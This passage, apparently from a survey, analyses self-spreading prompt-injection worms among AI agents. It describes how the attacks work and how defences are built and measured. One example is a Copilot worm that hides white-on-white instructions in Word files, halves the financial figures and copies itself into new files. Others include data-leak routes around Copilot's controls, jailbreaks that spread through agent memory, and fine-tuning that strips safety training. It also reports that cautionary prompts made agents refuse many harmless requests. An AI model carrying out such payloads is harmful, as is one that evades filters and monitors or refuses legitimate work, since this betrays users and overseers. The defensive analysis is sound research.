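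They also report that existing attack methods often struggled to find such text. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because it means a payload that can jailbreak one agent often can't spread. The study is a 2024 workshop paper that used text generated by an optimisation program, so it is poor evidence of how today's models would behave. But like Xiao's reworded payloads, it shows that rewriting alone isn't a reliable defence.

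### Why a rare behaviour can still be drawn out

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering could be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument about training in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They argue that if training leaves a behaviour with any probability, however small, some prompt will bring it out.

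1. Treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$). Before any prompt, the bad one has a small weight $\alpha$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

2. The attacker writes a prompt $s$ made of $n$ sentences that are typical of the bad source.
3. The model continues the text in front of it, so the prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the good source become

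$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

4. Assume that the two sources differ enough for each new sentence to favour the bad one by at least $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the transmission rate.) After $n$ sentences, the odds are then roughly $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$ or lower.
5. The odds shrink exponentially with $n$, so a long enough prompt makes the bad source dominate. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of length

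$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

exists that brings the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making the bad behaviour rarer does little to help the defender. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30, and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With values of 18 and 5, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and five sentences are enough to bring it out. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs six sentences.

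A system prompt that tells the model to behave well helps more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. In an experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat began to behave badly after about three sentences without a system prompt and about one sentence later with one. Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was about five times higher in the trained chat model than in the same model before that training. They therefore conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though they call the evidence preliminary.

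The proof treats the model as a mixture of a good and a bad source. Nobody can separate a real model this way, so the experiments used a copy of the model trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad source. The proof also requires the bad source to stay bad after every possible prompt, and the difference between the sources to persist however long the text gets. The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ was zero, but that is very hard to check. The theorem also doesn't cover a service with filters around the model. A filter would probably detect a prompt full of text typical of a badly behaved source easily.

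The theorem also applies less well to worms than to requests for forbidden information. It guarantees that some prompt will make the model misbehave, but not that a prompt exists that will make the model reproduce it, which a worm needs in order to spread through the model's text. Assistants routinely quote emails, though, so an attacker who only wants the payload quoted doesn't need to draw out rare behaviour, and the theorem adds little to the attacker's chances.

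### Limits on filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that allows some model outputs and blocks others based on their meaning. A model that follows instructions well can use a reversible code, such as a cipher, to turn a blocked text into an allowed one. If the reader can undo the code, the allowed text carries the blocked content, so the filter should block it too. Because the filter has no information about which codes the reader can undo, it must block everything or nothing to be consistent.

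The argument assumes that the model can apply any such code accurately. Models make mistakes at this, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that they make fewer with a code interpreter. The argument also assumes that the reader knows how to undo the code. A person looking for forbidden instructions can arrange that in advance, but the next reader of a worm is an assistant that has had no contact with the attacker. The decoding instructions would have to travel with the payload in readable form, and a filter could look for them.

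Glukhov and colleagues also connect the filtering of programs to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory. They propose treating filtering as a security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring, much as supporters of the third view would.

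Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) present two results in *Jailbreak Paradox*, a paper marked as work in progress. One is that a perfect jailbreak classifier cannot exist for every model. They assume that the most powerful possible model can be jailbroken, then attach a perfect classifier to it. The combination would be better than the most powerful possible model, which is a contradiction. But their assumption that even this model can be jailbroken is close to what they set out to prove.

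Their other result, that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one, is more convincing, because the weaker model can't judge an attack that uses a language or skill it lacks. They illustrated this with three jailbreaks translated into Tamil. GPT-4o correctly judged all six responses from two weaker models but only one of its own three, and Llama 2, which barely knew Tamil, judged none correctly. Nine responses are far too few to show a general pattern. The practical advice for an operator is the same as that of Wei and colleagues, to use a filter about as capable as the model it protects.

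Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a more rigorous mathematical argument for the claim about weak filters. They use time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can write quickly but that take a known amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open a puzzle that contains a harmful instruction and obey the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell such a puzzle from a harmless prompt, so it can't catch every harmful prompt.

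The theorem shows that a model of this kind can exist. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that stylised weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem does not establish how often an ordinary email assistant would open a puzzle and follow the instructions inside.

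The result also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probes, which read the model's activations. An operator could also get around it by giving the filter as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful might as well replace the model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter itself behaved safely. For email, though, an operator might run the same model twice, once to check the message and once to act on it, and accept the extra cost.

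They prove a related result for output filters. The proof assumes a model whose harmful answers look exactly like harmless ones, and a standard of harm that the filter can't consult. The result is a real concern for something like a business plan with hidden consequences. It is less relevant to a payload that an assistant writes into an email, because the harm lies in text that the next assistant must be able to read.

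### What an imperfect defence still achieves

All of these results are compatible with a defence that stops most attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors, which are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. But they do not consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if an attacker can beat it with a day's use of rented hardware. In the table above, no defence more than quadrupled the median number of tries needed to break Gemini. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence took more tries to break than Gemini did behind any of the seven products, which is some evidence in favour of training.

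Making jailbreaks more expensive to find protects less against a worm than against other attacks, because the attacker can spread the cost over every victim. It can still help if the cost exceeds what anyone will pay. *Share-Borne AI Virus* stopped its search for a jailbreak against Grok 4.6 because of the expense, but a criminal might have continued with a larger budget or switched to a weaker model.

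Developers can also adapt their training to new attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, experience with image classifiers shows that training produces real robustness only when the developer keeps searching for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack searched for. GPT-Red does this on a large scale, and Nasr and colleagues can fairly be criticised for testing no model trained this way. Even so, attacks selected for their strength still often beat GPT-5.6, both in OpenAI's held-out tests and in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

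One adaptive search, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, failed against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that carried a short warning. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 tries, so the 150 or more payloads tried on Haiku were a reasonable effort. But the Haiku test was one search by one team, and it did not include the human attackers who did best in the contest.

The title *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a defender who publishes a defence and then waits, but with a worm the defender can respond again. Once a payload's text is in thousands of mailboxes, an operator can update a filter to catch it, as in the rapid response approach. The attacker can then respond only by releasing a new payload or by arranging for the old one to change. One of AgentWorm's payloads changed by fetching new instructions from the attacker's website, so limiting which sites an agent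 can contact makes updated filters more useful.

Models may also change the payload without the attacker's help. *AgentWorm* notes that when each agent rewords the payload, a filter that looks for an exact string will miss it. But because rewording also weakens the payload, an attacker has some reason to prefer exact copies, which are the easiest to catch.

The best reply to the adaptive results is that a worm has to work again on every later host. Suppose a search finds a payload that takes over one mailbox and would also work in one in fifty others. The infection grows only if each infected assistant reaches more than 50 others before it loses the payload. Most adaptive studies, including that of Nasr and colleagues, don't report the fraction of other hosts on which a payload works, because their payloads are designed for each target separately. Yu and colleagues found that making this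 fraction high takes a special search.

How much protection this gives depends on how alike the hosts are. If every assistant in a company runs the same model behind the same filter, a payload that beats one assistant faces the same defences at all the others, and only the contents of the mailboxes differ. An attacker can prepare for those differences by testing on many simulated mailboxes, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* did. If the assistants run on different models with different filters, the payload has to beat several defences that may fail on different inputs. A developer could measure the difference by taking the payloads that an adaptive search finds and replaying them, unchanged, in mailboxes and on models that the search didn't use.

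## Which channels and which agents the defences reach

A filter can't stop a payload that arrives by a route it doesn't check. Many services check what the user types, but when the Morris II client drafted a reply, the user's request was harmless and the payload came from the client's own database. AgentWorm's payload sat in a file that the software reloaded at every start. A defence also protects only the agents that have it, and the next agent to receive a payload may run on another developer's model, or on one that its owner has retrained.

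### Documents

Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, has more than 30 million paid seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) showed how a payload could pass through Copilot from one Word document to the next.

1. The attacker shares a document that contains instructions in text a reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page.
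2. An employee asks Copilot to draft a report and attaches the document as source material. Copilot may also find the file by itself while it searches the employee's online storage.
3. The software strips out the formatting before it passes the text to the model, so the hidden instructions look like the rest of the document.
4. Copilot alters the report, and in the demonstration it halved the financial figures. It also copies the instructions into the new file, where they are invisible again.
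5. A colleague uses that report as a source for another one, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. The attacker's original file is no longer needed.

The worm spreads only when a person drafts or edits something with Copilot while an infected file is in the context. Its speed therefore depends on how quickly people reuse one another's documents. The payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spreads in much the same way, but Copilot copied the worm without help from an attacker's website. Willison (2026) called the worm the first hidden-text attack he had seen that deliberately replicated itself.

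Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported the problem to Microsoft privately and gave the company time to fix it before he published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy sent Microsoft his report, with videos and the exact prompts |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released its first fix, a redesigned editing feature |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked and that a new one did |
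| 14 July | Microsoft released its second fix, which moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published, 144 days after his first report, and withheld the wording |

The first fix stopped the payload Microsoft had seen but missed a rewording from the same week, as adaptive testing would predict. The second failure bears more on the case for training, because a payload that copies itself got through even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One researcher's demonstration can't show how often that happens, and Microsoft's software around the model may have made the attack easier or harder than it would be elsewhere.

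Microsoft told The Register that it had addressed the reported findings and uses safeguards at several points to block malicious instructions, according to Infobae's *Un malware oculto en Word puede engañar a la IA de Microsoft* (2026). Måløy wrote that the attack still worked with every current measure in place and that no robust fix existed for the wider class of attacks. Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant only that it had addressed the particular wordings he had sent. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reported after publication that another fix was in preparation, and later coverage has not reported a complete fix.

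Måløy doubts that a filter in front of the model would solve the problem. He argues, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced its output. A separate guard model has the same weakness. Judging is difficult, as he says, but a separate guard helps more than he allows. A guard that can only return a verdict does no damage itself when a payload fools it, so the attacker's text must both fool the guard and take over the agent. Adaptive attackers have managed this against many detectors, though it takes them more tries.

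The invisible text is easier to deal with than the instructions it contains. Ordinary software can find letters that match their background, then remove them or show them to the user before the model reads anything. Running the same check on the finished report would catch the copied payload, because a financial report has little use for invisible text. Måløy advises customers to review documents before giving them to Copilot, but an infected file looks ordinary when opened. An attacker could put the payload in plain view on page 60 of an annex, so this check wouldn't stop every attack of this kind either, but it would force the payload to appear where a reader might notice it.

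Måløy also proposes that each generated document carry a record of its sources and of the changes the model made. Telepolis notes that this would help people trace an infection but not prevent it. Tracing matters a good deal for documents, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed with heavily shared files. The record could also prevent some infections if the software acted on it, for example by treating every report drafted from an outside file as outside material, much as RTW-A does with tainted files.

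### The same assistant, three ways in

The Word worm was Måløy's third finding about Copilot in 2026. iTnews describes the other two, which did not involve copying. Microsoft's three fixes differ in how many users they protect.

| Where the payload came from | What it could do | What the fix reached |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise | Save an unwanted memory, which lasted across web and work sessions until the user deleted it | Every customer, with no action on their part |
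| An email from outside the organisation | Change meeting times in a daily summary, or add internal material to a reply to the attacker | Customers that have switched on the label for external senders |
| A Word document | Alter a report and copy itself into the new file | The original wording of the attack |

A company's assistant, running the same model throughout, could have been fully protected against the first attack and unprotected against the second. The second fix also requires the software to label each message with its source, so the model lacks that information if an operator omits the label.

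Defences on outgoing routes have gaps too. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) covers ReLeak, three flaws that let an email make Copilot send out private data. After a similar attack in 2025, Microsoft had restricted the sites from which a browser could load images, because an attacker can hide stolen data in an image's address. The rule covered only the browser, so researchers at Cato AI Labs got another Microsoft service to fetch the address. In a second version, they had Copilot save the link in a file, and a background service then visited the link. The third version sent data out of the sandbox where Copilot runs code, which Microsoft's documentation had described as closed to outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Microsoft began releasing patches on 17 September, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used the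 flaws in a real attack.

Copilot refused the ReLeak instruction when it came as a direct order but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. The model's training and Microsoft's injection filter both covered the email channel but failed to recognise the attack. The leaks succeeded because the controls on outgoing data, which were meant to stop leaks after such a failure, covered one route out and missed others.

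### Memory

A check on incoming messages can catch a payload only before it enters an agent's memory, because the agent's own software supplies the text after that. Whether the payload spreads to other agents depends on how agents share their memories.

If all the agents in a system read from one common store, a single bad entry is available to every agent at once and does not need to survive any copying. Ju and colleagues studied attacks on shared memory of this kind in 2024. The common store also helps the defender, who has only one place to check and clean.

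Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, studied agents that each keep their own memory, as agents in healthcare might to protect patients' privacy. They simulated towns of 20 agents running on Llama 3 8B. One agent in each town, the attacker, held false information, such as a wrong answer about which restaurant was best. In each conversation, one agent asked a question, the other searched its memory and answered, and the first agent saved the answer. Then they swapped roles. After up to 150 rounds, the researchers gave every agent a multiple-choice test and measured the share of answers that matched the attacker's.

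They compared two attacks. One added an optimised string to the false claim so the memory search would rank the claim highly. The other also added a string that made the model repeat the whole text in its answer, so the next agent would save all of it. The table gives the highest share of misled answers, averaged over towns in which few, half or nearly all of the agents started with correct information.

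| Who could talk to whom | No optimised text | Optimised for retrieval | Optimised for retrieval and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| Neighbours in a line | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| Everyone with one central agent | 14% | 20% | 39% |

Without the copying string, the attack failed when agents were connected in a line or a star, because models answered in their own words and left out the optimised string. By the third retelling, the false claim no longer had an advantage in the memory search. Men and colleagues call this "toxicity disappearing". Adding the copying string more than doubled the attacker's success in the line. The effect was even larger in a town of 100 agents who could all talk to one another, where success rose from 32% to 85%.

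Limiting which agents could talk to each other kept the stronger attack to fewer than half of them, while in the fully connected town it reached nearly all of them. Giving agents correct information in advance was less dependable. When the agents were connected in a line, the share of misled answers fell from 56% when almost no agent knew the truth to 31% when almost all did, but in the fully connected town it rose from 80% to 99%.

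The percentages are of little use today, because Llama 3 8B is a small, old model, the optimisation was specific to the model and the questions, and the test counted false beliefs without checking whether an agent would carry out a harmful action. The finding that should last is that the check belongs at the step where the software writes another agent's answer to memory. The payload arrived as an answer from another agent, not from a user, and every copy had to pass through that step. Zha and Wang's typed memory acts there, though a false restaurant recommendation in the right format would still pass.

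### Messages with no instruction in them

Even if every channel is checked, the checks can only find what the messages contain. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues), a March 2026 preprint, tested whether one agent could influence others on a subject that none of their messages mentioned.

The method relies on accidental associations inside a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, a prompt that expresses a preference for the number 613 also makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found these associations by trying all thousand three-digit numbers and keeping the ones with the strongest effect. They then set up six agents in a chain, where each agent talked only to the next. The first agent was told in its system prompt to favour the number and was asked to spread that preference. The others had ordinary prompts. Afterwards, the researchers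 asked every agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations in which an agent had named the animal, which were under 1% of the total.

Talking about any number changed the agents' answers somewhat, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. For the lion, the ten chosen numbers raised the rate by an average factor of 20 in the first agent, 6.3 in the second, 5.0 in the third, 3.3 in the fourth and about 2 in the last two. The effects were weaker for most of the other nine animals. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Letting the conversation run back up the chain made no significant difference, and measurements on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

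A preference for an animal is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made agents more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the third scored 73.8% on average after a conversation about a "deceitful" number and 74.2% after one about a "truthful" number. The gap is statistically significant but tiny. The same model scored 78.7% with no conversation, so nearly all of the fall came from talking about a number, whichever number it was.

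The preprint argues that such a bias would get past both content filters and paraphrasing, but the experiments included neither. The claim is plausible for a filter that searches for the forbidden subject, since the word "lion" never appears. It is weaker for other filters, because the first agent's messages openly praise a number and try to spread the preference. This is odd behaviour for an office assistant, and a filter that looks for requests to pass something on might flag it. The claim is stronger for paraphrasing, which would probably keep the number.

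This bias also fades with each agent it passes through, whereas a copied payload reaches the tenth agent at full strength. Nobody has shown that the bias can make an agent send or delete a file. The associations differ between models, so a number that means "lion" to one model would mean nothing in particular to an agent running on a different one. For now, the attack demonstrates a blind spot in content filters, but a limit on what an agent may do would still apply to a biased agent.

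### Tasks divided among agents

A check on single messages can also fail when every message is readable and none contains anything wrong. Suppose one agent lists the employees who approve payments, a second writes a polite template for an overdue invoice, and a third sends a prepared text to a list of addresses. An office might ordinarily ask for any one of these, but together they carry out an invoice fraud.

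As with Xiao's paired cases, any filter that allows the three legitimate requests also has to allow identical messages that are part of a fraud. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about individual users, who can ask a model for permitted pieces and assemble a forbidden answer from them. Agents can assemble the pieces inside the system, so no person has to see them together. An attacker can split a payload in the same way if one agent eventually reads all the parts.

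The defender therefore has to check where the parts come together. In a single company's system, the software can keep one record of each task across all the agents involved, and examine the whole record before any agent sends a message or runs a command. The check that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL does this for one agent. Agents run by different companies usually have no common record. If the invoice template comes from one firm's assistant and the list of names from another's, each operator has only a harmless part.

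### Agents that the developer does not run

A developer's safety training reaches every copy of a model only as long as nobody changes the weights. Many companies change them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples, for instance to teach it their customer service style. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that hold the safety training, and nothing protects that training from being changed.

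*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attackers could fine-tune models to give detailed answers to harmful requests of almost any kind, whether they had the weights or used the fine-tuning services sold by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attack got past those companies' moderation of training examples, and newer models appeared to be more vulnerable. Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that fine-tuning changed a model most at the first few tokens of its answer, where safety training is also concentrated, and proposed limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model at those tokens. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose such a limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

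These results concern harmful requests, and a model that has stopped refusing them might still ignore instructions planted in an email. That seems unlikely to hold for every fine-tuned model, since both behaviours come from the same general type of training. The developer's measurements of resistance may not apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, also loses the other tools. It can't filter the input to a copy on someone else's computer, see a payload spreading there, or replace last year's version with a better one. Open-weight models have also tended to do worse in the tests. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, took up the attacker's goal more than twice as often as those on GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI runs itself. Attackers may also prefer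 open-weight models for developing payloads, because they can test as often as they like without anyone noticing.

Many services combine models from several developers, often using an inexpensive one to sort incoming mail and a stronger one to plan and act. This can mean that the model least resistant to jailbreaks reads outside text first. When it passes on what it has read, the stronger model receives the payload as a message from a fellow agent, as in the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues. An operator can instead have the most resistant model read outside text, but this costs more per message.

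The developer of one of those models can still train it to give messages from other agents no more authority than a web page, whoever built the agent that sent them, which at least makes its own model less likely to spread a jailbreak. It can also filter everything that enters or leaves the models it hosts, including the fine-tuned ones. A customer's fine-tuning doesn't affect these filters because they are separate from the model's weights, and this is one of the better arguments for the second view. Before a fine-tuned model goes into service, the developer can test it with jailbreaks known to spread between agents and compare the results with those of the original model.

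A company that hosts a model for thousands of operators is also in a good position to notice a worm. It could see the same odd paragraph in the traffic of 40 unrelated customers, which is a strong sign of a worm, while each customer would see it only once or twice. This requires comparing customers' private text, which some contracts forbid, although software can compare fingerprints of passages without anyone reading them.

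Outside its own service, a developer has to rely on other people to put defences in place, and its own defences may not be enough to bring a worm below the epidemic threshold. It can publish a guard model alongside open weights, ask the maintainers of agent frameworks to turn protections on by default, and send samples of a new payload to competitors so that they can update their filters. The samples help only agents that someone still maintains, and an assistant that its owner set up a year ago on downloaded weights may never receive an update.

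## What the defences cost in usefulness

An agent trained to be warier may refuse reasonable requests from other agents, and an input filter may delay or block harmless messages. People tend to switch off defences that get in the way of their work, so these problems also affect how many agents the defences protect.

### A simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how much cooperation a group of agents loses when its members become more suspicious. They simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents, including a project manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. The agents could message one another and run code that controlled a laboratory robot.

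1. The researchers sent Atlas an ordinary research goal, and Atlas began to hand out work.
2. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other agents, never Atlas or Deng. It gave a false reason, such as an emergency, for mixing chemicals that would explode.
3. The run ended when an agent ran code telling the robot to make the mixture, when the agents stopped exchanging messages, or when they reached a message limit.

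The agents mostly passed the instruction on in their own words. The researchers tried four defences, each on all seven agents. Two added text to the system prompt. The other two, which the paper calls vaccines, gave the agents false memories of having safely handled a malicious request. The requests in these memories were unrelated to explosions; one, for example, was to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address.

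To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages, from runs without an attack and gave them six harmless but unusual instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the agents complied. The table gives averages over five models.

| Defence | What it added | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 76.7% | 87.1% |
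| Passive instructions | Advice to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | Advice to work against the spread of malicious instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | A memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | A memory of refusing and warning the other agents | 90.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of messages that compromised agents sent, by up to 2.8 for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions. But the written instructions made agents much less cooperative. With either set, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but the share of odd instructions it followed fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and 16.7% with active ones.

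The false memories barely reduced usefulness on this measure, so the "tax" in the title applies to only one of the two types of defence. The active memory was the safest on average, but only by a small margin. In 180 runs each, it had 18 explosions and the two sets of instructions had 22 and 23. Results also varied by model. The instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory in half its runs with or without the passive memory.

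The models, which also included an earlier version of GPT-4o, date from January to August 2024 and are now old. The study covered only one laboratory, one kind of harm and 12 simple attack prompts. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd instructions is only a proxy for working well together.

The proxy is also flawed for worms, because a subtle payload looks like a harmless but unusual request from another agent, as with OpenAI's email that asked for a reply in Spanish. An agent that still follows 87% of such requests would probably follow the one in that email too. Some of the cooperation that the written instructions removed may therefore have been worth losing, and the false memories may protect only against requests that look dangerous.

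### Newer models on programming tasks

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Groups of GPT-5.4 agents worked to fix several faults in the same software project, and in some runs one compromised agent tried to insert security holes.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Faults fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 55.5% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 64% | 62.5% |
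| Monitor: a small model judges each action | 12% | 52.0% |
| Guardian: a similar check that remembers earlier actions | 12% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM: one model reads outside text and passes a summary to the model that acts | 48% | 46.5% |

Only the dual-LLM design caused a statistically clear drop in usefulness, 9.2 percentage points compared with the same tasks run without it. Its summaries leave out details that the acting model needs, even when no one is attacking. The safety instructions did not measurably reduce usefulness, but they did not measurably protect against the compromised agent either.

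The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks, but the agents tried another approach and carried on, so performance hardly changed. Raising the monitor's threshold reduced wrong blocks from 27 to 3 but raised the attack success rate from 12% to 30%. By Hagag and colleagues' own figures, the monitor still cut the attack success rate by 42 percentage points, compared with 60 before, although they say the change forfeits most of the security gain. The attacks were fixed templates, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all of these defences.

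These results don't refute the earlier study, because finishing an assigned task differs from doing an unusual favour for another agent. GPT-5.4 with safety instructions might refuse every odd request and still fix the same number of faults. Giving it the odd instructions from the laboratory study would test this directly.

Keeping agents' memories separate can slow a payload, but it can also make the agents less useful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), GPT-4o agents that could all contact one another did 97.6% of harmless tasks correctly with a shared memory and 81.0% without. Sharing memory made Llama 70B more vulnerable to attack and GPT-5.4 slightly less so.

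*PropGuard* (2026) claims to avoid most of the trade-off by tracing harmful messages back to their source and suppressing only their influence. This is plausible, since most of the agents' exchanges would continue as before, but the evidence comes from its developers' own experiments.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Filters on incoming messages have another problem, which is that attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 messages in a million carry a payload, and that a check catches 95% of payloads and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. In a million messages, it flags 9 or 10 payloads and about 5,000 harmless messages, so only about 0.2% of the flagged messages are malicious. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are malicious, $r$ the share of these that the check catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flagged messages that are malicious is

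$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Raising $r$ to 100% barely changes the result. $f$ would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the flagged messages to be malicious.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same effect for a detector that looked excellent on an ordinary test. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 89% when one message in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

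The cost depends on what the software does with a flagged message. Consider someone who receives 100 messages a day:

- **Blocking.** This person loses a harmless message every two days, while a real payload arrives only about once in 1,000 days.
- **Asking the user.** The user sees about 500 false warnings for every true one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users already approve 97% of the permission requests that its coding agent shows them. Most of those requests are probably safe, but people who nearly always approve are likely to stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.
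- **Human review.** At one minute per message, a reviewer would spend about 83 hours on each million messages to find 9 or 10 payloads, and would have to read thousands of private emails.

Responses that do little harm when they are wrong make more sense at these rates. Claude Code scans tool results for injections and, according to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one, without blocking the text. An operator could also let a flagged message through but require approval before the agent writes to anyone new during that task.

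If a worm is spreading and one message in 100 carries its payload, the same check flags 9,500 payloads and 4,950 harmless messages in a million, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. The number of flags nearly triples, so a filter that is nearly useless for warning individual users can still reveal an outbreak. Software can also group similar flagged messages and show a reviewer one example from each group. Some groups would consist of newsletters and standard forms, but there would be far fewer than 5,000 such groups.

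### Adding a slower check

A second check on the flagged messages, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, can clear most false alarms. Suppose a slower model catches 95% of the payloads it sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless messages. About 9 payloads and 250 harmless messages out of the million would remain flagged. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.2% to about 3.5%, and review would take just over four hours. The slower model reads only one message in 200, so even if each reading took 100 times as much computation as the first check, total computation would rise by only half.

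The 5% assumption matters because the harmless messages that the first check wrongly flags are the ones that look most like attacks. Figures for Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them, suggest that 5% is realistic. Claude Almanac reports that the fast first stage wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% for both stages together, measured on 10,000 requests inside Anthropic. If the traffic was similar, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms.

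Each stage can also miss real attacks. In the example, the two checks together catch about 90% of payloads, while the first check alone catches 95%. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Payloads are so rare in ordinary traffic that missing another 5% of them matters little, but during an outbreak an operator might prefer to act on the first check alone.

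### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may read dozens of messages and tool results in one task, and a single false alarm can stop it. If a task involves $n$ checks, each with an independent false-positive rate $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

| False-positive rate per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
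| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

A rate that seems tolerable for a chatbot can therefore be unworkable for a group of agents that exchange 200 messages.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how often detectors would block harmless tasks by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks present, and running fifteen detectors on the 339 results. An older Protect AI detector flagged 3.5% of the results, which would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks. Its successor flagged 30.1%, which would have stopped 69.1%. PIGuard would have stopped 59.8%, though it resisted adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro better than the other defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. It classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

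Some newer detectors do much better. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped 2.1% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for the first Prompt Guard. A 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms in 339 results, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, which would interrupt over a third of tasks with 50 checks. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, its false-positive rate was 0.7%. When Liu set the detector's threshold to allow 1% false positives, it caught 82% of a set of known attacks.

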